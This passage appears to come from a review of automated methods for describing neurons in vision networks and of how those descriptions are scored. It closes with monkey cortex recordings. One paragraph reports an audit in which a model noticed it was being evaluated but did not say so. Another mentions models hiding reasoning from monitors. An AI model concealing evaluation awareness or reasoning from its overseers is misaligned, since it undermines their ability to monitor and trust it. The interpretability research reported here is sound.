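Suppose the dog-fur channel is strongly active on 4,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 10,000 pixels, and 3,000 pixels are in both groups. The overlap is 3,000 / (4,000 + 10,000 − 3,000) = 0.27. If the label "cat" covers 6,000 pixels and the channel is strongly active on 500 of them, its overlap is 500 / 9,500 = 0.05. The description is therefore "dog". The overlap is low partly because the label "dog" also covers eyes, noses and smooth ears, where the channel is not strongly active. "Fur" would probably fit better, but the computer can choose it only if it is on the list. For the same reason, a unit that seems to detect whiskers can be given the description "cat".

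Describing a polysemantic unit takes more than one concept. Compositional Explanations, an extension of Network Dissection, joins concepts with logical words such as OR. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 4,000 pixels, of which 2,000 fall on cats and 1,500 on cars, and each label covers 3,000 pixels in total. The overlap is 0.40 for "cat" and 0.27 for "car", but 3,500 / 6,500 = 0.54 for "cat OR car". However, a formula may fit by accident. A list of 1,200 concepts contains about 720,000 pairs, and some of these will match a unit's activity in one dataset but be unrelated to what excites it.

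Everything below the cutoff counts as inactive, so the formula describes only strong responses. Clustered Compositional Explanations divides the unit's range of activations into five bands and writes a separate formula for each. For CLIP's East Africa unit, it might find flags in the top band and people in a middle one, if both were on the list. INVERT, a related method, works with labels for whole images and chooses the formula with the highest AUC, which is the probability that a random image that fits the formula excites the unit more than a random image that doesn't.

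Labelling images pixel by pixel takes a lot of work, so Bau and colleagues later used a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. But as Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, this limited the list of concepts to what the model could recognise. CLIP-Dissect uses a list of words instead of labelled images. It uses CLIP to estimate how well each of 3,000 common English words fits each probe image, then chooses the word that best matches the images that excite the unit. Researchers can therefore add a concept by typing a word instead of outlining an object in hundreds of photographs.

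The choice depends on CLIP, which can be too coarse to separate "dog" from "fur" when most of the photographs contain both. FALCON, a similar method, takes its phrases from a collection of 400 million captioned web images, so it has many more to choose from. It also compares the strongest images with images that excite the unit only weakly, and drops phrases that don't distinguish them. If "grass" fits both groups, for example, it probably isn't what the unit responds to.

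Linear Explanations gives each concept in a description a numerical weight. The description "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts an activation of 3 for a photograph of a dog, 2 for a cat, 5 for both together and 0 for neither. "Dog OR cat" would not show that dogs excite the unit more. The concepts come either from the dataset's own category labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, which estimates the probability that each concept is present. If SigLIP gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", the predicted activation is 2.6.

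Such a formula also partly answers the complaint about vague explanations. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may be better than English for explanations. Two people who read "3 × dog + 2 × cat" will make the same prediction for any photograph as long as they agree on what is in it, which is not true of "furry, animal-like things". But the formula can't express anything outside its list, so for the high-low frequency detectors it would be some combination of objects that happen to appear in front of blurred backgrounds.

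### Writing freely

MILAN, which learned from crowd workers' descriptions of 20,272 units, was the first method to generate its own sentences. Its captioning network takes the highlighted regions of the top-activating images and builds a sentence word by word, so it can combine words in ways no annotator did.

Left to itself, such a network tends to produce safe phrases. "Animals" is a likely thing for an annotator to write about a great many units, including the dog-fur channel. MILAN therefore looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

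PMI = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here d is a description and E is the set of highlighted regions. The first term measures how likely an annotator would be to write d about these regions, and the second how likely an annotator would be to write it about any unit. Suppose the probabilities for "animals" are 20% and 10%, and those for "dog fur" are 5% and 0.1%. "Animals" is the more likely phrase, but it is twice as likely for this unit as for others, whereas "dog fur" is 50 times as likely. The PMI is 0.7 for "animals" and 3.9 for "dog fur", so MILAN chooses "dog fur".

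The same calculation can favour phrases that are too specific. If the probabilities for "curly brown dog fur" are 0.1% and 0.001%, its ratio is 100, and it scores higher than "dog fur" even though hardly any annotator would write it. This may be one reason why *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) finds that MILAN often fails to capture broad concepts and describes units too narrowly.

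Describe-and-Dissect combines pretrained models, so it doesn't need a collection of human descriptions. One model captions each crop from the top-activating images, and a language model summarises the captions into candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes images from the candidates, and the unit's responses to these images help to choose a description.

These steps can fail because the captioning model describes each crop on its own, before anything compares the crops. For a high-low frequency detector, it might write "a microphone", "a hummingbird's head" and "a laptop's pointing stick". These crops all contain a contrast between sharp and blurred areas, but if no caption mentions it, the language model can't recover it. A model that accepts several images at once avoids this problem because it can compare them before it writes anything, and this became the standard procedure.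 For example, the baseline method in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* gives a language model the five images that most excite a feature.

### An agent that runs experiments

All of these methods except Describe-and-Dissect stop once they have a description, and even Describe-and-Dissect doesn't start over if every candidate description does badly. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which appeared in 2024, works in repeated rounds. It begins by giving GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?" and instructions for using a set of tools.

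Atkinson and Feucht list what the tools do:

- return the dataset images that most excite the unit
- generate an image from a text prompt with Stable Diffusion
- edit an image according to a written instruction
- have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe an image
- record an experiment, so that its results appear in later prompts

GPT-4V selects the next tool based on the activations from the previous experiment. For the dog-fur channel, it might propose "dog heads" from the top-activating photographs, generate images of a hairless dog's face and a shaggy flank, and change the description to "dog fur" after comparing their activations. A researcher making this comparison by hand would first have to find or draw the pictures.

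Editing is the most useful tool for separating what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it, because an edit is supposed to change only one thing in the picture. If removing a branch from under a bird leaves the activation unchanged, the unit probably doesn't respond to branches. But an editing program may also alter the bird's feet or the light when it removes the branch, and a generator given a prompt for a cow will usually add grass. The unit responds to the resulting picture, including any changes the agent didn't request. The agent can check the picture with its description tool, but this means relying on another model.

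MAIA can do more than describe single units. Its developers applied it to a network trained on dog photographs with misleading backgrounds, and it found neurons that indicated a dog's breed regardless of its surroundings. A simple classifier built on only these neurons did better on the test photographs than one built on all the neurons. In another task, MAIA looked for categories in which an ImageNet classifier favoured one kind of example over others.

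Zaigrajew and colleagues object that such agents are complicated and hard to follow. Like Ji and colleagues, they prefer a fixed procedure with smaller models, but the two groups fix different parts of it.

### Discarding descriptions that fail

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* presents a method called SIEVE, which first decides which units in a network's second-to-last layer to describe. For each unit, it divides the 99th-percentile activation by the median activation, so values of 6 and 0.5 give a ratio of 12. Units whose ratio falls below a threshold get no description, because even their strongest responses may be noise. Earlier methods would produce a confident phrase for these units anyway. The rule would also exclude a unit that responds in a graded way to something present in nearly every photograph, such as brightness, even though that unit has a clear function.

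For each remaining unit, the software takes 20 strongly activating images and crops them to the region where the activation is highest. It converts the crops into lists of numbers and sorts them into groups, choosing the number of groups that makes them most compact and distinct. CLIP then compares each group with a predefined list of concepts. If s(x, t) is the similarity between crop x and concept t, the score of a concept for a group of n crops is

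g(t) = [s(x₁, t) + s(x₂, t) + … + s(xₙ, t)] / n

The two highest-scoring concepts become hypotheses. The method groups the crops before naming them, so a unit with ten crops of cats and ten of cars gets separate hypotheses for cats and cars instead of a vague phrase that covers both.

In the last stage, Stable Diffusion generates images from each hypothesis. The activation rate is the share of these images that excite the unit strongly relative to its activations on the probe images. One unit in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had two hypotheses drawn from the photographs that activated it most strongly. "Curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, and "small round beards" only 0.26. SIEVE rejects the second, although both had looked plausible from the photographs.

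Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86% for SIEVE on ResNet-50, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gap arises because SIEVE uses the activation rate to decide which descriptions to keep.

The check can also miss a description that is too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, every picture of a golden retriever might excite it, so "golden retriever" would have an activation rate of 1 even though poodles excite the unit just as much. Checking a description only against the top-activating images passes descriptions that are too broad, so using both tests would catch both mistakes.

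### Searching among phrases

LINE does without top-activating images and searches for a phrase in much the same way that activation maximisation searches for an image. The computer first runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories through the network. It then sets up a scoreboard for each unit with the names of the five categories that excite it most and five random ones. The search continues in rounds:

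1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL makes five realistic pictures of the concept, with varied angles and lighting.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, which gives five activations for the unit.
4. The average of the five becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept that generalises the best three, and the software scores it the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the description. The software also rescores the ten starting concepts using generated pictures, so describing one unit takes about 105 pictures in all.

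If the scoreboard includes "strawberry" and "cherry", for example, the language model might propose "red fruit". One real unit started with the label "pool table", but the search found that "weightlifting" excited it more, and the last step tried the broader "physical exercise". On average, about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined lists.

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the average activation over AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum too early. If every picture of a dog excites a unit more than every comparison photograph, "dog" has an AUC of 1. "Shaggy dog" can't score higher, even if it raises the average activation from 4 to 7. With the average as the score, the search can keep improving the description.

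But searching for the highest average shares a weakness with optimised images, because it finds only what activates the unit most. If shaggy dogs give a unit an average activation of 7 and long-haired cats give 6, the description will be "shaggy dog", although "long fur" would be more accurate. The scoreboard still lists the cats, so a person who reads all of it can find them. Five pictures are also a small sample. If a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 2 across pictures, an average of five has a standard error of about 0.9, so the top average among 21 concepts will tend to be high partly by chance.

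The language model in this loop receives only words and numbers, not images, so it could reach "brown streaky texture" only by inferring why dogs and a spoon both score well. The image generator's prompt also begins with "A realistic photo of a", which suits objects better than edges or gratings. Zaigrajew and colleagues concentrate on deep layers, where objects matter most. As a further check, they used an image-editing model to remove the named concept from pictures and measured how far the activation fell.

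LINE needs only the unit's activations, not the network's weights or gradients. DEXTER, which also searches for a text prompt, has to pass gradients through the image generator. This uses a lot of memory and often restricts such methods to older generators.

### Adding a feature to a blank picture

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* presents a method for explaining features without showing the model any photographs. The method requires an image network already connected to a language model. The researchers used Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which can both answer questions about pictures, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each model's image network.

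To explain a feature, they give the model a plain white image. When the image network reaches the chosen layer, they change the list of activations v at every position to

v + α · d

where d is the feature's direction and α sets how strongly to add it. The remaining layers process the altered activations as usual and pass the result to the language model, which receives a prompt to describe the picture. Since the picture is blank, the content of the answer should come from the feature. The researchers chose α by trying it out on 500 features, and found that black images or random noise worked about as well as white.

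A language model might produce a plausible description no matter what is added to the activations. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the procedure with random vectors of the same length, and with the directions of other randomly chosen features. These descriptions scored much worse, so the description does depend on the feature.

Steering helps the language model avoid naming an animal when a feature responds to the background. From one feature's top-activating images, the model wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With steering, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries and did not mention a bird. Among the 300 features for which the two approaches differed most on one measure, the researchers counted those whose descriptions named an animal instead of the background. They found 125 in each model when the language model saw the top-activating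 images with a heatmap over them, and none with steering.

The 300 features are extreme cases, so the mistake must be less common among features in general. Hiding every part of the photographs where the feature was inactive is also a simpler remedy, and it reduced the count from 125 to 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. A heatmap leaves the bird visible, and the language model often describes it even though the heatmap highlights something else.

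Unlike the other methods, steering shows what the rest of the model does when a feature is active. Top-activating images show what makes the feature active. The two should usually agree, but they don't have to. For example, steering a feature that is active for palm trees might lead the language model to describe a beach, and someone who saw only that description would wrongly predict how the feature responds to palm trees in a car park. The approach can't be applied directly to a classifier such as GoogLeNet, which has no language model attached.

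The researchers therefore combined the two methods in a hybrid, which gives the language model the five top-activating images and adds the feature's direction while the image network processes them. The hybrid produced better descriptions than either method alone on most measures. Descriptions from top-activating images also tended to be more accurate when steering had produced a similar description, so agreement between the two is a useful sign of accuracy.

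### What people still supply

The methods differ in which of the three steps they automate (gathering images, describing them and testing the description) and in what people have to prepare.

| Method | Steps automated | Prepared by people | Depends on top-activating images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations | gathering, describing | pixel labels for each concept | yes, on regions above a cutoff |
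| CLIP-Dissect | gathering, describing | word list | yes |
| Linear Explanations | gathering, describing | category labels or word list | no, it fits the whole range |
| MILAN | gathering, describing | three descriptions for each of 20,272 units | yes |
| Describe-and-Dissect | gathering, describing, part of testing | prompts | yes |
| MAIA | all three | prompts and tool instructions | partly, as one of its tools |
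| SIEVE | all three | concept list | yes |
| LINE | all three | category names and labelled photographs to start from, prompts | no |
| Steering | describing; no images to gather | prompt | no |
| Steering with top-activating images | gathering, describing | prompt | yes |

The methods at the bottom of the table still rely on a great deal of human work, which other people did earlier for another purpose. CLIP, the image generators and the models that describe pictures all learned from pictures with captions. They are best at naming what people mention in captions. People seldom mention that one side of a picture is sharper than the other, so software that can describe pictures in free text won't necessarily recognise such a pattern.

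The prompt also affects the description. A prompt for the main object in a set of pictures will produce the name of an object, even for a feature that responds to texture. The steering researchers kept the prompts for their methods as similar as possible, so that differences between the descriptions would come from the methods.

### Reading activations as text

Steering adapts an idea from language models, where researchers had prompted a model to describe its own internal representations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models specifically for this task. One copy of a model turns a list of activations into a passage of text, and a second copy turns the text back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original. This resembles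 a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle instead of a list of features, so nobody has to describe the features afterwards.

The training does not directly reward true or readable text, so the second copy could in principle learn to decode phrases that carry the right information but mislead a human reader. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text became more informative as training went on. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but had not mentioned this in its output. They confirmed these findings with independent methods.

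Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the concern that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes monitors that directly inspect internal activations more urgent.

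## How accurate automatic descriptions are

If a unit is accurately described as responding to dog fur, pictures of dog fur should activate it and other pictures should not. Researchers score a description by comparing these expected responses with the unit's actual activations. Scores differ in which images they use and how they make the comparison, and the ranking of description methods can change with the score.

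### A unit that responds to huskies

In the most common human test, people judge whether a description fits the images that most activate a neuron. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which introduced Describe-and-Dissect, workers viewed a neuron's top ten images and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a description fitted most of them.

Suppose researchers run 10,000 images through a network, 4,000 of which show animals, and one unit fires on just 100 of them, all of huskies. The description "animal" fits all 100 images that activate the unit, so it gets a perfect score, just as "husky" does. But someone who relied on "animal" would expect the unit to fire on 3,900 images that leave it inactive.

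Correlation takes all 10,000 images into account. If the unit either fires or doesn't, and the description either fits or doesn't, the correlation is

r = (b − f × d) / √(f(1 − f) × d(1 − d))

where f is the share of images on which the unit fires, d is the share that fit the description, and b is the share for which both are true. For "animal", f is 0.01, d is 0.4 and b is 0.01, so r = 0.006 / 0.0487 = 0.12.

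The table adds two more descriptions, assuming that 1,000 of the images show dogs and 50 show husky puppies. AUC is again the probability that an image that fits the description activates the unit more strongly than an image that doesn't, with ties counted as half.

| Description | Share of the unit's 100 images that fit | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
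| Animal | 100% | 2.5% | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Dog | 100% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Husky | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Husky puppy | 50% | 100% | 0.997 | 0.71 |

People who see only top-activating images give the first score, recall, which is the same for "animal" and "husky". The second score, precision, is the same for "husky" and "husky puppy", and AUC is nearly the same for these two. Only the correlation is clearly lower both for descriptions that are too broad and for "husky puppy", which is too narrow.

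### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scores penalise descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. They started with the correct labels for a neuron, which mark the images or words that contain what it responds to. They imitated a narrow description by deleting half of the positive labels at random, and a broad one by doubling the number of positive labels with false ones. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

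Oikarinen and colleagues tested each score by adding false labels and by deleting correct ones. A score passed a test if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons. Recall never fell when they added false labels, and the kind of AUC in the table fell for only 53% of neurons when they deleted correct ones. Five scores passed both tests, including correlation and intersection over union, the overlap measure that Network Dissection uses. The researchers regard passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a score is good.

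Most of the failures involve neurons that rarely fire. In simulations of neurons active on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall fell when the researchers added false labels. The choice of score therefore matters especially for sparse autoencoder features, because training keeps most of them inactive on any given image.

The researchers also measured how well each score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones, using neurons whose function is already known, such as a classifier's category outputs. Correlation averaged 0.88, intersection over union 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

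Even correlation becomes unreliable when top-activating examples are overrepresented in the sample. The researchers who used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, which saves a lot of computation. If a similar sample for the husky unit had 25 top-activating images and 25 random ones, "animal" would fit all of the top images and about ten of the random ones, and its correlation would rise from 0.12 to 0.65. This may be why later tests found high error rates in some of the explanations that had scored best.

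### Generating images from the words

To calculate a correlation, a person or a model has to judge whether each image fits the description. CoSy, a benchmark from 2024, avoids this by generating images that should fit. As Zaigrajew and colleagues explain, an image generator first makes a set of pictures from the description. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. Finally, the software compares the unit's activations for the two sets, using AUC and the mean activation difference:

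MAD = (average for generated pictures − average for control photographs) / (standard deviation for control photographs)

If the generated huskies have an average activation of 2.5, and the control photographs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the MAD is 5.

CoSy can score any phrase that the generator can draw, without labels or human judges. But it has the same weakness as AUC in the husky example. Pictures of husky puppies would all activate the unit, and the few adult huskies among the control photographs would hardly change the score. CoSy also treats every control photograph as one that doesn't fit the description. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on generated pictures alone, because doing so favours descriptions that are too specific.

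A phrase can also score low because the image generator cannot draw the concept. LINE proposed "weighted axis", which scored low, but the generator may not have produced what the words mean, so the score doesn't rule out that the unit responds to the concept.

### The largest test with people

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five automatic methods by correlation, with people judging the images. They say no earlier study with crowd workers had done this.

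The researchers chose five methods, Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, after a preliminary test that used SigLIP, a model related to CLIP, to judge the images. To keep the comparison fair, they limited Linear Explanations and INVERT to one concept per unit. They then picked 100 units at random from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet.

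Workers saw 15 photographs at a time and selected those that contained, for example, a ground beetle. Two people judged each of 90 photographs for each of the 1,000 descriptions, for a total of 180,000 judgements.

Ninety photographs chosen at random from ImageNet's validation set would usually be useless. The set has 50,000 photographs, 50 in each category, so a random 90 would include none from a given category 91% of the time. The researchers instead favoured photographs for which both the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate of the fit were far from average. To correct for this, they weighted the photographs, so one that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random selection counts one twentieth as much.

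The other difficulty was that workers made mistakes. In a trial with five units that had clear meanings, they got about 13% of judgements wrong. When an object is rare, this error rate greatly lowers the score of a correct description. A worker with that error rate would select 87 of the 100 huskies in the earlier example, but also 1,287 other images, so the correct description, "husky", would have a correlation of 0.21 instead of 1.

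The researchers reduced the damage with Bayes' rule, which combines the workers' answers with how likely the object was to be there in the first place. If it appears in 1% of photographs and both workers select one, the probability that it is really there is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

If the workers disagree, the probability stays at 1%. A second version of the calculation starts from SigLIP's estimate for that photograph instead of 1%. The table gives the average correlations for both versions.

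| Method | ResNet-50, starting from 1% | ResNet-50, starting from SigLIP | Transformer, starting from 1% | Transformer, starting from SigLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

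Linear Explanations came first in every column. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, the two methods that use language models, did no better on average than INVERT and worse than CLIP-Dissect, which picks from a list of words. Oikarinen and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since both methods can write detailed and very accurate descriptions. One reason they suggest is that methods that start from the images that activate a neuron most strongly produce descriptions too specific to cover weaker activations, whereas Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations. The other is that methods based on language models are less consistent, and a few very bad descriptions lower their average.

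The SigLIP columns may overstate the accuracy of Linear Explanations, because the version in the study learned its concepts from SigLIP's outputs. It also leads in the other columns, but by less. On ResNet-50, its lead over Describe-and-Dissect is 0.02, and each average has a standard error of just over 0.01, so the difference could be due to chance. Describe-and-Dissect's low score on the transformer may be partly due to a bug that Zaigrajew and colleagues later found in how its published code crops images for such networks.

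All of these correlations are low. At 0.19, a description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Workers' mistakes are only part of the reason, because Linear Explanations reached just 0.24 and 0.30 in the preliminary test, which used no human judges. Allowing only one concept per description also makes the correlations much lower. When a version of the method that uses ImageNet's own labels could combine several concepts, about four per unit, its correlation on ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.29. People did not judge these longer descriptions, which are harder to understand and cost more to check.

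The study covered only late layers of networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers left out Network Dissection after the preliminary test, but they note that it might do better in earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes, because its labels suit those better. Language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because the images that activate them most strongly are more representative of the rest. The workers were not experts, so the results may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge.

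### What checking and describing cost

Each judgement in the study cost 0.4 cents, including Amazon's fee. Having three people judge all 50,000 photographs would cost about $600 per description. Having two people judge 90 photographs cost $0.72 per description, or $720 for all 1,000. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 with random photographs and simpler ways of combining the answers. The cheaper method loses some precision. In the trial with five units, correlations estimated on a similar budget were off by an average of 12% to 16%, depending on the version of Bayes' rule.

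Describing the units sometimes cost at least as much as checking them. MAIA, running on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, cost about $65 for the 100 units in ResNet-50 and $116 for the 100 in the transformer, including second attempts for about 10 and 20 units, respectively, that got no description the first time. That is $0.65 to $1.16 per unit, roughly three to five times the 24 cents that MILAN's researchers paid for three human descriptions of each unit. MAIA's cost also covers running experiments.

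The researchers tried to save money by running MAIA on three open models that accept images, but the models could not reliably write working code for MAIA's tools. Describing all 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 layer takes CLIP-Dissect about five minutes on one graphics processor, Linear Explanations an hour, Describe-and-Dissect 55 hours and MAIA 255 hours.

### Scores from 2026

LINE, which uses the small language model Llama 3.1 8B to search for a phrase, has the best results on CoSy. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared it with three older methods on six combinations of network and training data, with 100 units in each. They also calculated correlations over real photographs, with SigLIP as the judge.

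| Method | Language model | CoSy AUC | CoSy MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | none | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | none | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

Describe-and-Dissect ranks last by AUC but second by correlation. It has a higher correlation than LINE on the two networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

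LINE's search also looks less useful when measured by correlation than by AUC. Without any search, the best of its ten starting concepts gives an AUC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.045. The search raises the AUC to 0.95 but the correlation only to 0.047. One would expect this from a search for the strongest activation. LINE and CoSy used the same image generator. When the researchers gave LINE a different one, its AUC fell slightly, to 0.93, and its correlation hardly changed.

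Correlations from different studies are not comparable. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19 on the last block of ResNet-50 in the preliminary test by Oikarinen and colleagues but 0.03 on the same layer here, although both studies used SigLIP to judge the images. One possible reason is that the two groups converted SigLIP's output into predictions differently.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, the study that adds a feature's direction to a blank picture, used larger language models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and InternVL3 with 14 billion. It reports an AUC on generated pictures, much as CoSy does. For Gemma 3, descriptions from top-activating images with heatmaps scored 0.79, those from steering alone 0.68, and those from the hybrid method 0.84. The corresponding scores for InternVL3 were 0.78, 0.66 and 0.83.

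One of its results shows that testing a description with generated pictures can miss a mistake. Gemma 3 named an animal instead of the background far more often when it saw heatmaps than when the researchers hid the inactive parts of the images. Yet the descriptions from heatmaps had the higher AUC, 0.79 against 0.72. A likely reason is that a generated picture of a bird on a branch also contains the branch, so a feature that responds to branches will be active even though the description emphasises the bird. The descriptions from partly hidden images scored slightly higher on overlap with the active region, 0.21 against 0.20.

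Ji and colleagues also tested SIEVE, which uses CLIP to choose from a word list, on ResNet-50's category outputs, where the right answer is known. SIEVE had a large lead over CLIP-Dissect in activation rate, but here the two methods' descriptions were about equally close in meaning to the category names, with both scoring 0.79.

Evidence is mixed on whether a stronger language model helps. The descriptions produced by steering improved as Gemma 3 grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the benefit levelled off. They adapted the GPT-2 procedure to images by cutting each image into 16 squares and having a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe every square. Gemma then read the captions and activations, explained the feature, and predicted its activation for the squares of new images.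 The correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.20 for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, 0.33 for 4 billion, 0.35 for 12 billion and 0.33 for 26 billion.

The captions may explain the difference. Gemma cannot recover a detail that LLaVA left out of a caption, whereas steering passes the feature to the language model without a caption. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the correlation dropped to about zero, so the captions did carry useful information. However, half of the test images were top-activating ones, which makes broad descriptions look better than they are.

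None of this overturns the ranking from the human study. All four comparisons leave out Linear Explanations, and a limited literature search found no repeat of the human study with newer models. But in that study MAIA used GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1 8B, both far behind the best models of late 2026. The two systems' results are therefore weak evidence about what an agent like MAIA could do with a current model.

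### Several meanings and plausible mistakes

A description that covers only one meaning of a polysemantic unit is too narrow. Suppose a unit fires on 60 images of cats and 40 of cars, and these are all the cats and cars among 10,000 images. The description "cat" still has an AUC of 0.998, because every cat activates the unit and the cars are rare. Its correlation is only 0.77, a sign that the description is incomplete.

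LINE's search that moved from "pool table", with a score of 0.88, to "weightlifting", with 1.46, may be such a case. It found "weightlifting" on its third attempt and then mostly tried weights and bars. "Pool table" still had the second-highest score at the end, but the final description omits it. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to settle on one meaning. They found that joining the top three concepts into one description consistently improved the scores, though the result can be wordy or consist of synonyms.

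In the last step of the same search, the language model proposed "table-based exercise" to cover both pool tables and weightlifting. The phrase scored only 0.66, but it is fluent and the model gave a plausible reason for it, so a reader who didn't see the score would have no reason to doubt it. Vague descriptions can also make a failure hard to notice. Describe-and-Dissect produced "various perched creatures" for one unit, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute to crops too small or unclear for the captioning model to identify what they showed.

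An average over many features can also overstate how accurate the descriptions are. In language models, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to a layer's activity tend to be harder to interpret than others. In the typical autoencoder, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied about 8% of the activity on any input. If every feature counts equally, poor descriptions of these ten barely affect the average.

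### What the words leave out

Some descriptions fail because they omit context. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the example of a neuron that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. "Grass" fits every active region, yet it would wrongly predict a response to an empty lawn. A longer phrase can solve this problem if the method considers one.

Words are also a poor way to convey how strongly a unit responds. Suppose a unit's activation depends on how much of the picture a dog fills. Its activations are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for five photographs of dogs, and 0 for five photographs without dogs. "Dog" is correct for all ten, but its correlation with the activations is 0.83 because it treats the five dogs alike. Part of the shortfall in published correlations therefore arises because researchers ask people only whether the thing described is present,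 not how much of it there is.

Other properties are hard to name. Chiaburu and colleagues found that most of the frequent words in Gemma's explanations were generic, and they point out that captions discard visual information. Even strong models may have this problem. Lad and colleagues, who used Gemini 3.0 Pro to describe neurons in monkeys, suggest that some of the simple patterns that suppress neurons in primary visual cortex may be too basic to put into words.

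### Words and pictures for the same unit

The obvious way to compare descriptions with pictures is to give some people a unit's description and others its top-activating images, then have both groups predict the unit's response to the same new photographs. A limited search of the literature found no such experiment. Borowski and colleagues tested predictions from pictures without words, while the workers in the study of five methods judged images from words alone.

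*SAEExplainer* (2026) comes close to comparing descriptions with examples for language models. Three people each read descriptions of 50 features and chose which of two texts would activate each feature. They were right for an average of 31.67 features (63%) with descriptions from an earlier method, Activation Oracles, and for more with the paper's own method. But nobody made the same choices using examples of activating text instead of descriptions.

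In a survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, sixteen people looked at images that activated a feature, wrote down what they thought it responded to, and predicted its activation on new images. Gemma did the same from captions. The survey covered two features, one for branches and one for water. Gemma's predictions had correlations of 0.66 and 0.88 with the real activations, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63 and varied widely. Most people had correctly identified branches and water, so they evidently found it harder to predict activations than to name the feature. Since Gemma had captions and the people had images, the difference in correlations could come from the reader or from the material.

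Scores from separate experiments cannot be compared directly, because a description with a low correlation can still do well on a two-choice test. People who saw top-activating photographs chose correctly between two new ones 84% to 92% of the time. Someone who knows only the description "animal", which has a correlation of 0.12, might have to choose between a husky and a random image that leaves the husky unit inactive. In 61% of cases the random image shows no animal, so the choice is easy. In the rest the person has to guess, and would be right half the time. Overall, they would choose correctly about 80% of the time.

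## Descriptions of neurons in monkey visual cortex

A program can find a unit's top-activating images in ImageNet in one run, but testing a living neuron takes longer because an animal has to look at each image. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026), macaque monkeys looked at a spot for 2.1 seconds at a time while 15 photographs appeared one after another. Each session covered 7,500 to 15,000 different photographs. At that rate, showing 1.2 million photographs would take 80 to 160 sessions, and experimenters can rarely keep recording from one neuron for that long.

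Repeating images also uses up recording time. A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same image appears, so experimenters often show each image many times and average the counts. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reuses recordings from three macaques in which each image appeared 31 to 51 times. Showing only 640 photograph-like images therefore took at least 19,840 presentations.

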